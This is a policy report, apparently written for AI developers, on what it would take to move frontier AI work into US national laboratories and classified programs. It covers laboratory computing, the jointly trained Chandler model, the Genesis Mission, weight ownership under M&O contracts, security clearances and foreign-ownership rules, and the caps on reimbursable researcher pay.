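Electricity is harder to supply. Two main transmission lines serve Los Alamos, and the laboratory has been trying to add a third. Some of the department's other sites have more room. In July 2025 the department chose four of them, Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, as places where private companies could build AI data centers and power plants. But a company that owned a data center on federal land would be a tenant of the government, and the M&O contract would not cover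 its staff or machines.

### How laboratory computers compare with a developer's

The Energy Department's supercomputers together use about 230 megawatts and provide more than 4 zettaFLOPS, according to *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026). A zettaFLOPS is a thousand billion billion calculations a second. The zettaFLOPS figure is for low-precision arithmetic, which suits AI but not most physics simulations.

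Amazon's data center for Anthropic in Indiana and the Stargate site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, were each due to reach about 1,000 megawatts in 2026, more than four times the power used by all the department's supercomputers combined. With equally efficient chips, each site would provide about 17 zettaFLOPS.

| | Power | Low-precision computing |
|---|---|---|
| All Energy Department supercomputers | About 230 megawatts | More than 4 zettaFLOPS |
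| One of the largest developer sites planned for 2026 | About 1,000 megawatts | About 17 zettaFLOPS, if equally efficient |

The comparison is rough, because a data center's total usually includes cooling and a supercomputer's may not. It probably makes the laboratories look better equipped than they are, because the department's total seems to count machines still being built, including its largest, which NVIDIA and Oracle are supplying to Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The machines are also spread across the country and shared by many research groups, so no single training run could use them all.

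Much of this capacity is also unclassified. Argonne does mostly open research. At Los Alamos, Hewlett Packard Enterprise is to build two machines with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips: Mission, for classified weapons work, and Vision, for open science. NNSA (2026) expects both to be fully operational in 2027 and 2028.

### The weapons laboratories' own models

The laboratories already train models of their own. In December 2025, Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* described a prototype language model named Chandler, which Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore had built together. Each laboratory has data that it cannot easily share with the others, so they used federated learning, a way of training one model on data kept in several places:

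1. The three laboratories put their data into the same format.
2. Each one trains a copy of the model on its own computers and data.
3. At the end of each round, the laboratories exchange their updated weights, and software averages them into a single model.
4. Each laboratory starts the next round from the averaged model.

The three laboratories each keep their own documents but share the model weights, so they first had to sign an agreement on how to handle the weights. Sharing weights is safer than sharing files, but a model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them. The researchers are still working on preventing this.

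Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said commercial models often answer questions about the laboratories' work badly because they have never seen the specialized data. Si Hammond of the NNSA said the agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified data. Chandler is a step toward that ability. But the announcement did not give the model's size or any test scores, or say whether the prototype had used classified data, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works.

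Three separately managed laboratories trained one model on different kinds of computer, including Livermore's El Capitan, then the world's fastest. The method may matter more to AI planners than the model, because a secret project could in principle use it to train across several guarded sites instead of one enormous one. Averaging weights once a round requires much less communication than ordinary training, but it can make a model worse, and the laboratories have not shown that the method works for a leading model.

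Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the three, has larger ambitions. Its paper *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* proposes using the laboratory's experimental results, including weapons-test data, to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research". It also proposes buying new supercomputers, testing AI systems for safety and security, and speeding up the design and production of weapons. A National Security AI Office already coordinates the laboratory's AI work.

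The document appeals for "sustained investment" and lists a government-affairs adviser as the contact. It contains no budget or schedule, and it doesn't define "frontier-class". A model that led the world in weapons physics could deserve the name and still be far behind commercial models at writing software. The weapons-test data would be much more useful for building that kind of model than for building one with leading general abilities.

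### The Genesis Mission

The department's main AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the Department of Energy (2025). All 17 laboratories take part. The program is building a shared platform that connects their supercomputers, experimental equipment and data with AI models.

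By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The newest 12 large awards totaled $159 million, or about $13 million each. They fund projects including a digital replica of a fusion reactor, a database of RNA structures, and software to design chips that survive radiation. Most of these projects apply AI to a scientific problem, and none would train a general frontier model.

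Companies provide a large part of the resources. Eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. Credits are worth less to the government than the same amount in cash because researchers can spend them only on the donor's products. They also usually pay for work on the donor's computers, where a laboratory could not put secret data without a separately approved system.

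The federal commitment is larger. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government was putting more than $5 billion into expanding the mission (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). By then, the consortium linking the program to its outside partners had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. A program this open would be hard to make secret, although its list of challenges includes designing weapons systems faster.

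Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the Genesis Mission. He wants Congress to appropriate more money for research and to write the program into law so that it survives a change of administration, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil disputed accounts that his office had diverted other research funds to Genesis. A developer that moved staff to a laboratory would depend on the same yearly appropriations.

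### What would change for a developer's staff

Researchers who joined a laboratory would work for its operator, such as Triad National Security at Los Alamos. Their employer could change at the next competition for the operating contract, even if they did nothing wrong. Most of their colleagues would be working on something other than AI.

Ownership of the weights would change the most. Under the department's standard M&O terms, the government owns the technical data and software that staff first produce under the contract. The terms predate large AI models and do not mention weights, but weights would almost certainly count as technical data or software. A developer that trained its next model under these terms would be building it for the government, and would need permission to sell it even if it were unclassified.

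If a developer has already trained a model with its own money, it can bring the model to the laboratory under a license that limits copying and use, as suppliers do with commercial software. Ownership would be less clear for a version that laboratory staff retrained on government data, so the two sides should settle it in writing before the retraining starts.

Inventions are easier to keep. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 generally lets universities and nonprofits own what they invent with federal money, while the government keeps a free license. Laboratory operators license the resulting patents to companies and share the royalties with the inventors. The act also lets the government own inventions from facilities that work mainly on nuclear weapons or naval reactors. If the operator is a for-profit company, the department owns its inventions by law unless it waives its rights, which it often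 does. Developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, so a patent clause would help them little if the data clause had already given the government the training records.

Laboratory employees can earn outside income, but their private interests can restrict the work they do at the laboratory. The department's rules have long allowed them to take outside work that does not interfere with their duties or use secret information. The rules also forbid employees to influence decisions in which they have a conflicting private interest. A researcher who still held Anthropic shares could probably study plutonium, but could not help the laboratory choose between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's. A team from one developer would constantly face such choices, so its members might have to sell their shares or leave purchasing and testing to others.

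Laboratory scientists publish, often in leading journals, but only after a review for classified and other sensitive information. Even the Los Alamos report on local spending has a release number, LA-UR-26-20219. Review is tolerable for a physicist whose field separates fairly cleanly into open science and weapons work. More of an AI researcher's work would be secret, because anyone who reads about a general improvement in training can use it. But many AI developers already publish little about their best methods, so staff who have accepted that would lose less than a university scientist would.

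### Lead the field or adapt other people's models?

Government laboratories have led the world in new technologies before. Los Alamos developed the atomic bomb, and for decades the weapons laboratories bought the fastest computers and taught manufacturers how to build them. In both cases the government was the main customer and could outspend everyone else. But in AI, private developers have more computing power, more experienced staff and far more customers than the laboratories do.

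Catching up would be very expensive. A 1,000-megawatt data center costs over $30 billion including chips, which is more than the department spent on research and development at all FFRDCs in fiscal 2025. Congress could provide that much in an emergency, but the laboratory would need new chips within a few years.

Glenn Lockwood, who moved from government supercomputing to the AI infrastructure business, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the government cannot attract leading AI staff just by spending more. It would need competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best people. He was criticizing a 2024 proposal that the government build its own AI systems, from chips to applications, alongside private ones and regulate the private industry like a public utility. He considers the Energy Department's partnerships with outside operators and computer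 makers a better model. His argument therefore favors a laboratory that works with AI developers over one that tries to replace them.

In a December 2026 account of the Genesis Mission's first year, Gil said the laboratories would adapt existing models by adding specialist knowledge and their own data, and would not build leading models independently, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. He estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, would have to supply about 75 percent of the AI output that the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers use. Outside companies would host these models, mainly to keep costs down.

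Gil was speaking for a science program, but a weapons designer cannot send classified questions to a commercial host. A weapons laboratory therefore needs its own copies of the models and its own computers, as with OpenAI's models on Venado. That is expensive, but much less so than training a leading model, and it lets the laboratory use a capable model with its rare data.

A laboratory could still lead if a developer moved in with its team, its software and enough chips, and if someone other than the laboratory paid for most of the computing. The government would contribute the land and guards. Under a standard M&O contract, however, the government would also own the new weights, so private investors would have little reason to pay for them. A developer should therefore not move its main training work to a laboratory until it has a separate agreement on who owns the models it trains there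 and what it may sell.

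## Clear the company, its owners and its staff

Whichever host a developer chooses, its researchers cannot open classified files until the government has granted a facility clearance to the company that employs them and a personnel clearance to each researcher.

### How a company gets its clearance

The steps for a company are in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*:

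1. **Sponsor.** A company cannot apply for itself. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it and show that it needs classified information for government work. The sponsor can do this while the company is still bidding.
2. **Application.** The company submits documents on its structure and ownership and fills in a form about its foreign ties.
3. **Key managers.** The company names a senior manager, a facility security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. All three need personnel clearances, so all three must be American citizens. The government can require the same of other leaders or formally exclude them from classified information.
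4. **Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).** The government reviews the company's foreign ties. If it finds a problem, the company must put a remedy in place before it can see anything classified.
5. **Decision.** The government grants a final or interim clearance. The company needs a separate approval to store classified material on its own premises.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which took 18 months to clear Anthropic, handles these cases for the Pentagon.

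The form in the second step can cause much of the delay. In March 2026, industry representatives told a federal advisory committee that the question on agreements with foreign persons was so broad that companies spent months gathering details of irrelevant commercial deals (NISPPAC 2026). A developer with business customers in dozens of countries would have many agreements to list. It must also report significant changes in its foreign ties within 30 days, which is demanding for a company that raises money often.

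A developer can confine the clearance to a subsidiary, because the government examines parent and subsidiary separately. If the government decides that the parent also needs a clearance, it must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. The joint venture of several developers that Aschenbrenner suggested would have to be a legal company, not just a contract between them.

### What foreign investors and managers give up

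Foreign shareholders do not automatically disqualify a company. Under the rules in the eCFR, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The remedies depend mainly on how much power the investor has:

| Remedy | When it may be enough | What the foreign investor gives up | What management gives up |
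|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | Any access to classified information | Very little; the board identifies the investor and certifies every year that the barrier works |
| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Any access to classified information | Sole control of security; at least one outside director with a clearance joins the board |
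| Special security agreement | The investor owns or controls the company | A majority on the board, and any unauthorized access | Sole control of security, and automatic access to the most sensitive information |
| Proxy agreement | The investor owns or controls the company | Its votes, which pass to American citizens with clearances; it keeps the shares | Its line to the owner; it answers to a board that includes the proxy holders |
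| Voting trust | The investor owns or controls the company | Its votes and legal title to its shares, which pass to trustees | The same as under a proxy agreement, with trustees in place of proxy holders |

Every arrangement except the board resolution requires a permanent security committee of the board. The security officer works under the committee's authority, and management needs the committee chair's agreement to appoint or replace that officer. The outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must have no earlier connection with the company or the foreign owner. Executives still run research and sales, but they can no longer overrule security decisions on their own.

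A special security agreement gives a foreign owner a direct say in the business, but it can limit the company's access to classified information. The government may have to find that access serves the national interest before the company can use top-secret information, special access programs, intelligence compartments, nuclear data or communications-security material. The Energy Department must also agree to any access to nuclear data, and the NSA to any access to communications-security material. Proxy agreements and voting trusts give the owner no say in most matters but don't limit the company's access. A foreign-controlled developer that needed the most sensitive information might therefore prefer a proxy agreement or voting trust.

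None of the five remedies forces an investor to sell. Even under a voting trust, the investor keeps the financial benefits of its shares, and the agreement can let it block a merger, a bankruptcy or the sale of the business. These terms would suit a fund that wants only a return, but not an investor that wants a say in how the company develops AI.

OpenAI's largest foreign shareholder is probably SoftBank of Japan, which said in December 2025 that it held about 11 percent. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and SoftBank has no publicly known right to a seat, so a board resolution might be enough to address SoftBank's stake. But SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. The government can require a company to change a contract, reduce its foreign income or physically separate its classified unit. It might require such measures if OpenAI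 wanted to train a classified model at a site that SoftBank had helped to finance.

Several of Anthropic's investors are owned by foreign governments, and the rules treat foreign government ownership as a separate risk factor. An Abu Dhabi state company bought shares in 2024 from the bankrupt exchange FTX, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in 2025, and Singapore's GIC co-led a funding round in February 2026. Such small holdings evidently do not prevent a clearance, since Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance. Bostrom would allow a single country a 20 percent stake. If that stake came with a board seat, the company would need at least a security control agreement.

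These checks may soon reach developers that do no classified work. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed a rule that would make many contractors on unclassified projects disclose their owners and reduce foreign influence where necessary, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026) adds that the Pentagon could apply the rule even to commercial-type contracts if a senior official saw a risk to national security. A developer that only sells finished models to the Pentagon should therefore document its foreign ties now.

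### How a researcher gets a clearance

The process for staff is largely the same for all contractors:

1. **Application.** The developer confirms that the person needs access for a classified contract. The employee proves citizenship, gives fingerprints and completes a long questionnaire. A recruit who has accepted a written offer can apply before starting work.
2. **Investigation.** Investigators check records and may interview the applicant, relatives, colleagues and neighbors. Top Secret and the Energy Department's Q clearance require a fuller investigation than Secret and the department's L clearance.
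3. **Polygraph.** Some agencies also require a polygraph test. The NSA and the CIA routinely do.
4. **Adjudication.** A government official weighs the findings, including foreign ties, debts and drug use, and decides whether to grant the clearance.
5. **Access.** The employee signs a nondisclosure agreement and sees only what the job requires. Intelligence compartments, special access programs and nuclear data each need further approval.
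6. **Continuous vetting.** Automated checks look for new problems, such as an arrest, for as long as the person holds the clearance.

The head of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told NISPPAC that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. The rate for AI researchers could be lower, because more of them have close relatives abroad. The 98 percent figure also leaves out people who never apply because they expect to fail or dislike the questions.

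Continuous vetting can cause delays long after the first approval. ClearanceJobs reports that DCSA has enrolled about 984,000 contractor employees in it, and companies complain that the agency has no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. An unresolved alert can stop a person from moving to a new program even while they keep working on the old one.

### How long it takes in 2026

DCSA's latest averages for contractor employees show that the final decision takes longer than the investigation:

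| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

DCSA had completed many of its old investigations, which sent a surge of cases to its adjudicators. By March 2026, 12,000 cases were waiting for a decision. Hiring more investigators would therefore do little good without more adjudicators.

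These averages cover every case, while older figures usually left out the slowest tenth. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance?* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in late 2025 on the older measure, so part of the increase since then comes from the change in method. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) still used the older measure for its government-wide figures for early 2026, which were 148 days for high-risk positions, including those needing Top Secret, and 85 for moderate-risk ones, against targets of 75 and 40. Contractors seem to wait longer, but the two sets of figures are too different to say by how much.

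Figures from before fiscal 2025 are less reliable. GAO found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate, a third of it by at least 20 percent. Officials say they have since corrected the main error in their method.

The Energy Department decides its own clearances under a separate procedure, which the eCFR links to the Atomic Energy Act. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) reported that the department's decisions became modestly faster in early fiscal 2025, though Top Secret cases still took longer than Secret ones. A planner should ask the department for its current times. Until then, eight months is a reasonable assumption for a Q clearance, because it requires the same level of investigation as Top Secret.

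The two departments are supposed to accept each other's investigations, so a researcher with a Top Secret clearance should not need a new investigation to work at Los Alamos. But the Institute for Law & AI found that people who move between agencies can wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept their clearance.

### Citizenship and country of origin

Only American citizens can hold a clearance. Naturalized citizens qualify, but permanent residents do not, however long they have lived in the country.

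The one exception is a limited access authorization. The government can grant it in rare cases to a foreigner with unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific contract, if no suitable citizen is readily available. It does not cover top-secret information, nuclear weapons data, intelligence or communications security, so foreigners who hold one still could not do most of the cryptography work for which the NSA wants clearances. It also covers only information that the United States could release to the person's country, so a Canadian engineer might qualify for a secret-level project, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not.

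Nobody has published a reliable count of how many frontier AI researchers are foreign citizens, and the figures writers usually quote measure something else. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), for example, says that nearly 50 percent of top AI researchers are originally from China. The underlying data cover researchers worldwide, including many who work in China, and assign them to the country where they took their first degree.

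A senior researcher at a leading American developer told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of the researchers at such developers were foreign-born and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. The estimate covers the right group, but it comes from one anonymous source, and "foreign-born" includes people who have since become American citizens. Each developer can get a much better figure by counting the citizens in its own employment records.

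Citizenship is also a crude measure of risk. Harris and Harris report that the Chinese state pressures people, including some American citizens, through their relatives and property in China. The citizenship rule would exclude a trustworthy Chinese researcher with no family left in China but allow a naturalized citizen whose parents live in Beijing to apply. Investigators would have to judge that citizen's situation individually, which takes time.

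### Example: 1,000 researchers

Suppose a developer wants to move all 1,000 of its researchers to top-secret work. Its facility clearance and secure rooms are ready, it has a contract that requires everyone's access, and it sends in all the applications on the first day. The other assumptions are rough:

- 600 of the researchers are foreign-born, and 100 of those have become citizens. With the 400 born in the United States, that makes 500 citizens.
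- 400 of the citizens agree to apply. The rest object to the questions, the restrictions or the work itself.
- 95 percent of the applicants eventually succeed, slightly below the general rate.
- The average wait is 243 days. About 5 percent of the successful cases finish within three months, 35 percent within six months and 85 percent within a year.
- If the government uses interim clearances, it gives them within three months to the 240 applicants with the simplest cases, who also get their final clearances first.

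| Researchers able to start classified work | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| With final clearances only | 20 | 130 | 320 |
| With interim clearances as well | 240 | 240 | 320 |

After a year, about two-thirds of the researchers, or 680 people, still could not start. Of these, 500 were not citizens, 100 had not applied, and only about 80 were waiting for a clearance or had failed to get one. Faster processing would help in the first few months but make little difference by the end of the year.

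The share of citizens has the largest effect on how many researchers could start within a year. If it were 35 percent instead of 50, about 230 could, and if it were 65 percent, about 420 could. Either total is close to the few hundred people in Aschenbrenner's plan, but the group might lack people with essential skills. If only six people know how to keep a large training run stable and four of them are foreign citizens, the project could stall even with 300 of their colleagues cleared.

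The first assumption is also generous, because a developer that began without a facility clearance and waited as long as Anthropic did would have nobody at work on any of the three dates, unless the government gave it an interim clearance. Getting secure rooms approved can take just as long. Industry representatives told NISPPAC that approving a facility takes 12 to 18 months.

A developer should therefore look for a sponsor before it recruits for a classified project. It should also list the people whose absence would stop the work, check which of them are citizens, and ask whether they would apply for a clearance.

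### Interim clearances

The government can grant a temporary, or interim, clearance before the investigation ends if nothing damaging has turned up. It normally lasts up to a year, and the government can withdraw it without a right of appeal. Foreigners cannot get one. The Institute for Law & AI reports that interim clearances can save several months, though some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are of little use.

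Interim clearances work less well for nuclear weapons research. An interim Secret clearance gives no access to nuclear weapons data. An interim Top Secret clearance gives access only up to the Secret level, and only if the person already has a final Secret clearance. A developer's team at a weapons laboratory would therefore mostly have to wait for final clearance decisions.

The main objection to interim clearances is that they let people in before the government has finished checking them. Harris and Harris's interviewees believed that a researcher could explain some valuable training methods to another expert in ten minutes. Withdrawing the clearance a few months later would not undo the disclosure. One compromise is to limit people with interim clearances to a single project and keep them away from the weights and the most important training methods.

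Official figures can make early starts look easier than they are. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80 percent of people going through government vetting can start work before a final decision. But only about half the agencies supplied data, and the figure includes many jobs that involve no secrets. People who are allowed to start work may also still lack permission to read classified files.

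### Clearing experts before a crisis

The Institute for Law & AI wants the government to be able to call in outside AI experts within days of an emergency, such as the theft of a model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. It proposes:

- a reserve corps of experts who get clearances in advance and keep their normal jobs until the government needs them
- contracts that keep outside experts on call in the same way
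- a fast track that moves AI specialists to the front of the clearance queue
- more consistent rules on past drug use, with shorter periods of review or waivers for critical experts.

Drug use within the past year often disqualifies an applicant, even if the drug was marijuana and the state allows it. A more lenient standard would probably bring in more AI researchers, but it would be hard to justify to a soldier or a welder who lost a clearance for the same drug use. The institute's answer is to limit waivers to people with documented, critical skills who pose little risk.

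A fast track would make other applicants wait longer unless Congress also paid for more investigators and adjudicators. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, so clearing the 400 applicants in the example would cost about $2 million, which is small compared with an AI budget. They would add less than 1 percent to the more than 120,000 investigations that DCSA already has pending.

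Clearing people in advance is harder for a developer than for the government. The contractor rules bar a company from building up a reserve of cleared employees, so each application has to serve a real contract. An on-call contract might meet this requirement if it included regular exercises with classified material. The exercises would also keep the clearances current, since a person who goes more than 24 months without access needs a new clearance.

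The institute designed these measures for short emergencies and left foreign citizens out of its study. The measures could get the first citizens on a developer's staff into a classified project sooner, but would not help the 500 non-citizens in the example.

### Private vetting

The private background checks that Harris and Harris prefer would use evidence they say the government's process misses, including public online information, dark web data, commercial advertising data and foreign-language records. An executive order would make joining the national AI project conditional on the results, and would let developers hire and dismiss people based on the checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits.

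Private investigators might well learn more than the government does about an applicant's life online, but they could not search intelligence files, where evidence that someone works for a foreign service is most likely to be. They would also examine researchers' private lives with fewer safeguards than the government offers, and a researcher who failed a private check might never learn why. Before the Pentagon denies a contractor employee a clearance, its lawyers review the written reasons, and in the year before March 2026 they rejected 90 of 1,024 as wrong in fact or law.

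The legal protection for employers is uncertain too. Federal civil rights law has an exception for jobs that are subject to an official security program, and an executive order might bring private checks under that exception. Courts would still have to decide whether a private firm's opinion is enough to qualify, especially if the checks mostly excluded people of Chinese descent. An executive order probably could not cancel employees' rights under state law.

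Private vetting also does not give anyone access to classified information under the current rules. Harris and Harris suggest greatly expanding limited access authorizations for foreign researchers, but this would not help much unless the government also relaxed the ban on holders seeing top-secret, nuclear and intelligence information.

Private checks are more useful for work that stays unclassified. A developer could start them now, without a sponsor, for everyone who can copy its models' weights, with its employees' consent. The checks would cover foreign citizens as well as Americans.

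## Set pay: what the government will reimburse

A contractor may pay its researchers any amount, even for classified work. Federal rules limit only how much of that pay the government will reimburse. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the contractor bills the government for its allowable costs and covers the rest itself. Under a fixed-price contract for a commercial product, the government usually pays the agreed price without reviewing what the contractor pays its staff.

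### The limit for each employee

The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 limited reimbursement to $487,000 a year for each employee. By 2025 the limit had risen to $671,000, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014*. Each year the government raises the limit in line with the Employment Cost Index, which tracks what American employers spend on pay and benefits, and rounds the result to the nearest thousand dollars.

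The limit for 2026 is probably $695,000. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which checks contractors' bills for the Pentagon, has usually announced the new figure in December. But in May 2026, DCAA's *MRDS*, a list of its audit memos, still had nothing on the limit more recent than the memo for 2025. Shire and Buchanan (2026), in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, applied the formula and got $695,000, the same amount the accounting firm Aprio had estimated. Both are private calculations, so a developer should ask its contracting officer for the official figure before billing.

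The limit covers every employee on cost-based contracts and subcontracts that any executive agency has awarded since June 24, 2014. Salary, bonuses, deferred pay and the employer's contributions to retirement accounts all count toward the limit. The government confirmed in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2016) that nonprofit organizations are not exempt, so the limit also applies to those that operate FFRDCs.

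The White House's *Contractor Employee Compensation Cap Overview* warns that the limit is not a "safe harbor", because auditors can reject even pay below it if that pay is unreasonable for the work. They may compare it with what firms of the same size, in the same industry and area, pay for similar commercial work. That comparison should help an AI developer, because its competitors also pay very well.

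### The exception for specialists

The head of an agency can make "narrowly targeted exceptions" to the limit for scientists, engineers and other specialists if the agency would otherwise lose access to skills it needs. For each person, the agency must consider what the job involves and how much of the pay would come from taxpayers.

Agencies seem to have used this power rarely, if ever. Nextgov's *Lower contractor compensation caps now law* (2014) reported that the Pentagon could already exceed its earlier limits but apparently never had. No agency used the new exception in fiscal 2014 or 2015, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Finalizes Rule Capping Allowable Compensation for All Employees*. The White House budget office must tell Congress about any exceptions in effect. Navy offices must report theirs every October, and the instructions in the Department of the Navy's *DOD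 Waivers of the Contractor Employee Compensation Cap* include standard wording for offices that have granted none. No exception after fiscal 2015 appears to be public, though agencies might not publicize one for a secret program.

An agency head would also have to defend the decision politically. Under the old formula, the limit rose from $763,029 to $952,308 in a single year, according to OFPP's *Determination of Benchmark Compensation Amount for Certain Executives and Employees* (2013). Congress responded in 2013 by replacing the formula and cutting the limit roughly in half. An exception for AI researchers could have taxpayers reimbursing twice the amount that lawmakers had objected to.

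Even so, the case for an exception is stronger in AI than in most fields. An agency could show that a particular person knows how to keep a large training run stable, that few other cleared people do, and that competitors would pay the same. Showing this for a thousand people would be much harder.

### Shares count, but options do not

Frontier developers pay much of their compensation in stock, and the government treats different kinds of stock very differently. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *31.205-6 Compensation for personal services* allows a contractor to claim the cost of shares it gives to employees. The contractor must value them at the market price on the first day it knows how many shares the employee will get. If a developer awards shares worth $1.5 million and they are worth $4.5 million when the employee receives them, the developer can still claim only $1.5 million.

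The government will not reimburse pay whose value is based on changes in a share price. This rules out stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed today, and stock appreciation rights, which pay the employee the increase in the share price. The government also will not reimburse dividends paid as compensation.

Luna Innovations, a Virginia technology company, tested the rule before the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over defense contracts. Luna had claimed about $2.29 million for options it granted in 2007. It had valued them with Black–Scholes, a standard formula with five inputs, including how much the share price moves. When Luna set that input almost to zero, the options lost more than half their calculated value. In *Luna Innovations, Inc*, Judge D'Alessandris therefore ruled that their value was based on price changes and that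 the government did not have to pay. But the rule had not clearly covered Luna's method, so the company was not penalized.

The same opinion describes an earlier case in which Raytheon gave managers shares based on how its stock had performed against competitors'. The board disallowed those costs too. It has not ruled out ordinary share awards, which D'Alessandris wrote would not appear to break the rules.

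The Federal Acquisition Regulation also disallows payments made in place of options, so a developer could not avoid the problem by replacing its options with cash. Nor can a company that changes owners bill the government for special bonuses to employees who stay. This rule would affect the merged national project that Aschenbrenner described, because a merged developer may need those bonuses to keep its team together.

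The government's rewrite of the regulation keeps these rules but renumbers their paragraphs. According to Schwabe's *FAR Council Releases Updates to FAR Parts 29 and 31*, most of the text on contract costs is unchanged.

A developer that expects to do cost-reimbursement work should therefore award shares, not options, to the people who will do it. If this requires a major change to its pay plan, the developer should show the plan to the government first, because otherwise it cannot assume that the new costs are allowable.

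### How AI pay compares

Researchers in government and at nonprofit centers earn far less than the reimbursement limit:

| Researcher | Annual pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal scientist | Up to about $197,000 in 2026 | Salary under the usual federal cap |
| Experienced national-laboratory scientist | Roughly $100,000 to $250,000 in recent years | Salary; a rough range |
| Mathematician at IDA's La Jolla center | $111,515 to $283,015 in 2026 | Advertised salary |
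| New doctorate at an AI company | Often about $390,000 in 2025 | Salary, bonus and stock |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | Nearly $1 million or more in 2025 | Salary, bonus and stock |

The federal figure reflects a 1 percent increase in the government's top pay rates, which the Office of Personnel Management announced in *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*. The two AI figures are rough and based on the Federation of American Scientists' comparison, but they show that the limit would not affect everyone. The government could reimburse all of the new doctorate's pay if the stock came as ordinary shares. The developer would have to cover about $300,000 of the senior researcher's pay.

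The developers' cash salaries are closer to the limit than their total pay is. In 2025 Business Insider reported on visa filings that listed salaries of $200,000 to $530,000 for technical staff at OpenAI and $300,000 to $690,000 at Anthropic. The filings cover only some foreign employees and leave out bonuses and stock.

Stock accounts for most of the gap. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very large awards can raise that average well above typical pay, and the value of the awards depends on what investors think the company is worth.

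The offers reported in the news are larger still. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times later reported that Meta had recruited a 24-year-old researcher with a package worth about $250 million over four years. Very few people receive such offers, but a planner should budget for them separately because one could cost more than the rest of a small secret team.

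### A worked example: $2.1 million a year

Suppose a researcher earns $600,000 in cash and $1.5 million in stock each year and works full time on a cost-reimbursement contract. At the 2025 limit, the government would reimburse at most $671,000 of the $2.1 million. The developer would have to cover at least $1.429 million, or about $1.43 billion a year for 1,000 such researchers. At the estimated 2026 limit of $695,000, the developer's share for those 1,000 researchers would fall to about $1.41 billion.

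The result also depends on the kind of stock and on whether the agency grants an exception:

| Stock and exception | Most the government refunds per person | Left for the developer | Left for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options, no exception | $600,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 billion |
| Shares, no exception | $671,000 | $1.429 million | $1.429 billion |
| Options, full exception | $600,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 billion |
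| Shares, full exception | $2.1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

An exception would not increase reimbursement for a researcher paid partly in stock options, because the cash salary is already below the limit and a separate rule excludes the options. If the researcher received shares instead, an exception could cover the whole package, provided the auditors agree that $2.1 million is reasonable.

The developer's loss could be larger than the table shows. Contractors usually recover overhead, such as the cost of offices and administration, as a percentage of pay, and Aprio notes that overhead on pay above a limit can be unallowable too. The limit also covers a full year's pay from all work, so if a researcher spends half the year on the contract, the developer would normally recover no more than half the limit.

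The government could afford an exception for a small team. Covering the full package for 30 cryptographers would cost about $43 million a year more than the ordinary limit allows. That is nearly half of what IDA's three sites for the NSA spent in fiscal 2025, but small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

### Who pays the difference

The $1.43 million has to come from someone, and the contract largely determines who that is:

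| Arrangement | Who covers the $1.43 million |
|---|---|
| Fixed-price commercial contract | The customer, if the price is high enough; otherwise the shareholders |
| Cost-reimbursement contract with a developer | The shareholders, minus whatever the fee covers |
| M&O contract at a national laboratory | The operator or its parent, if either is willing; otherwise the researchers, through lower pay |
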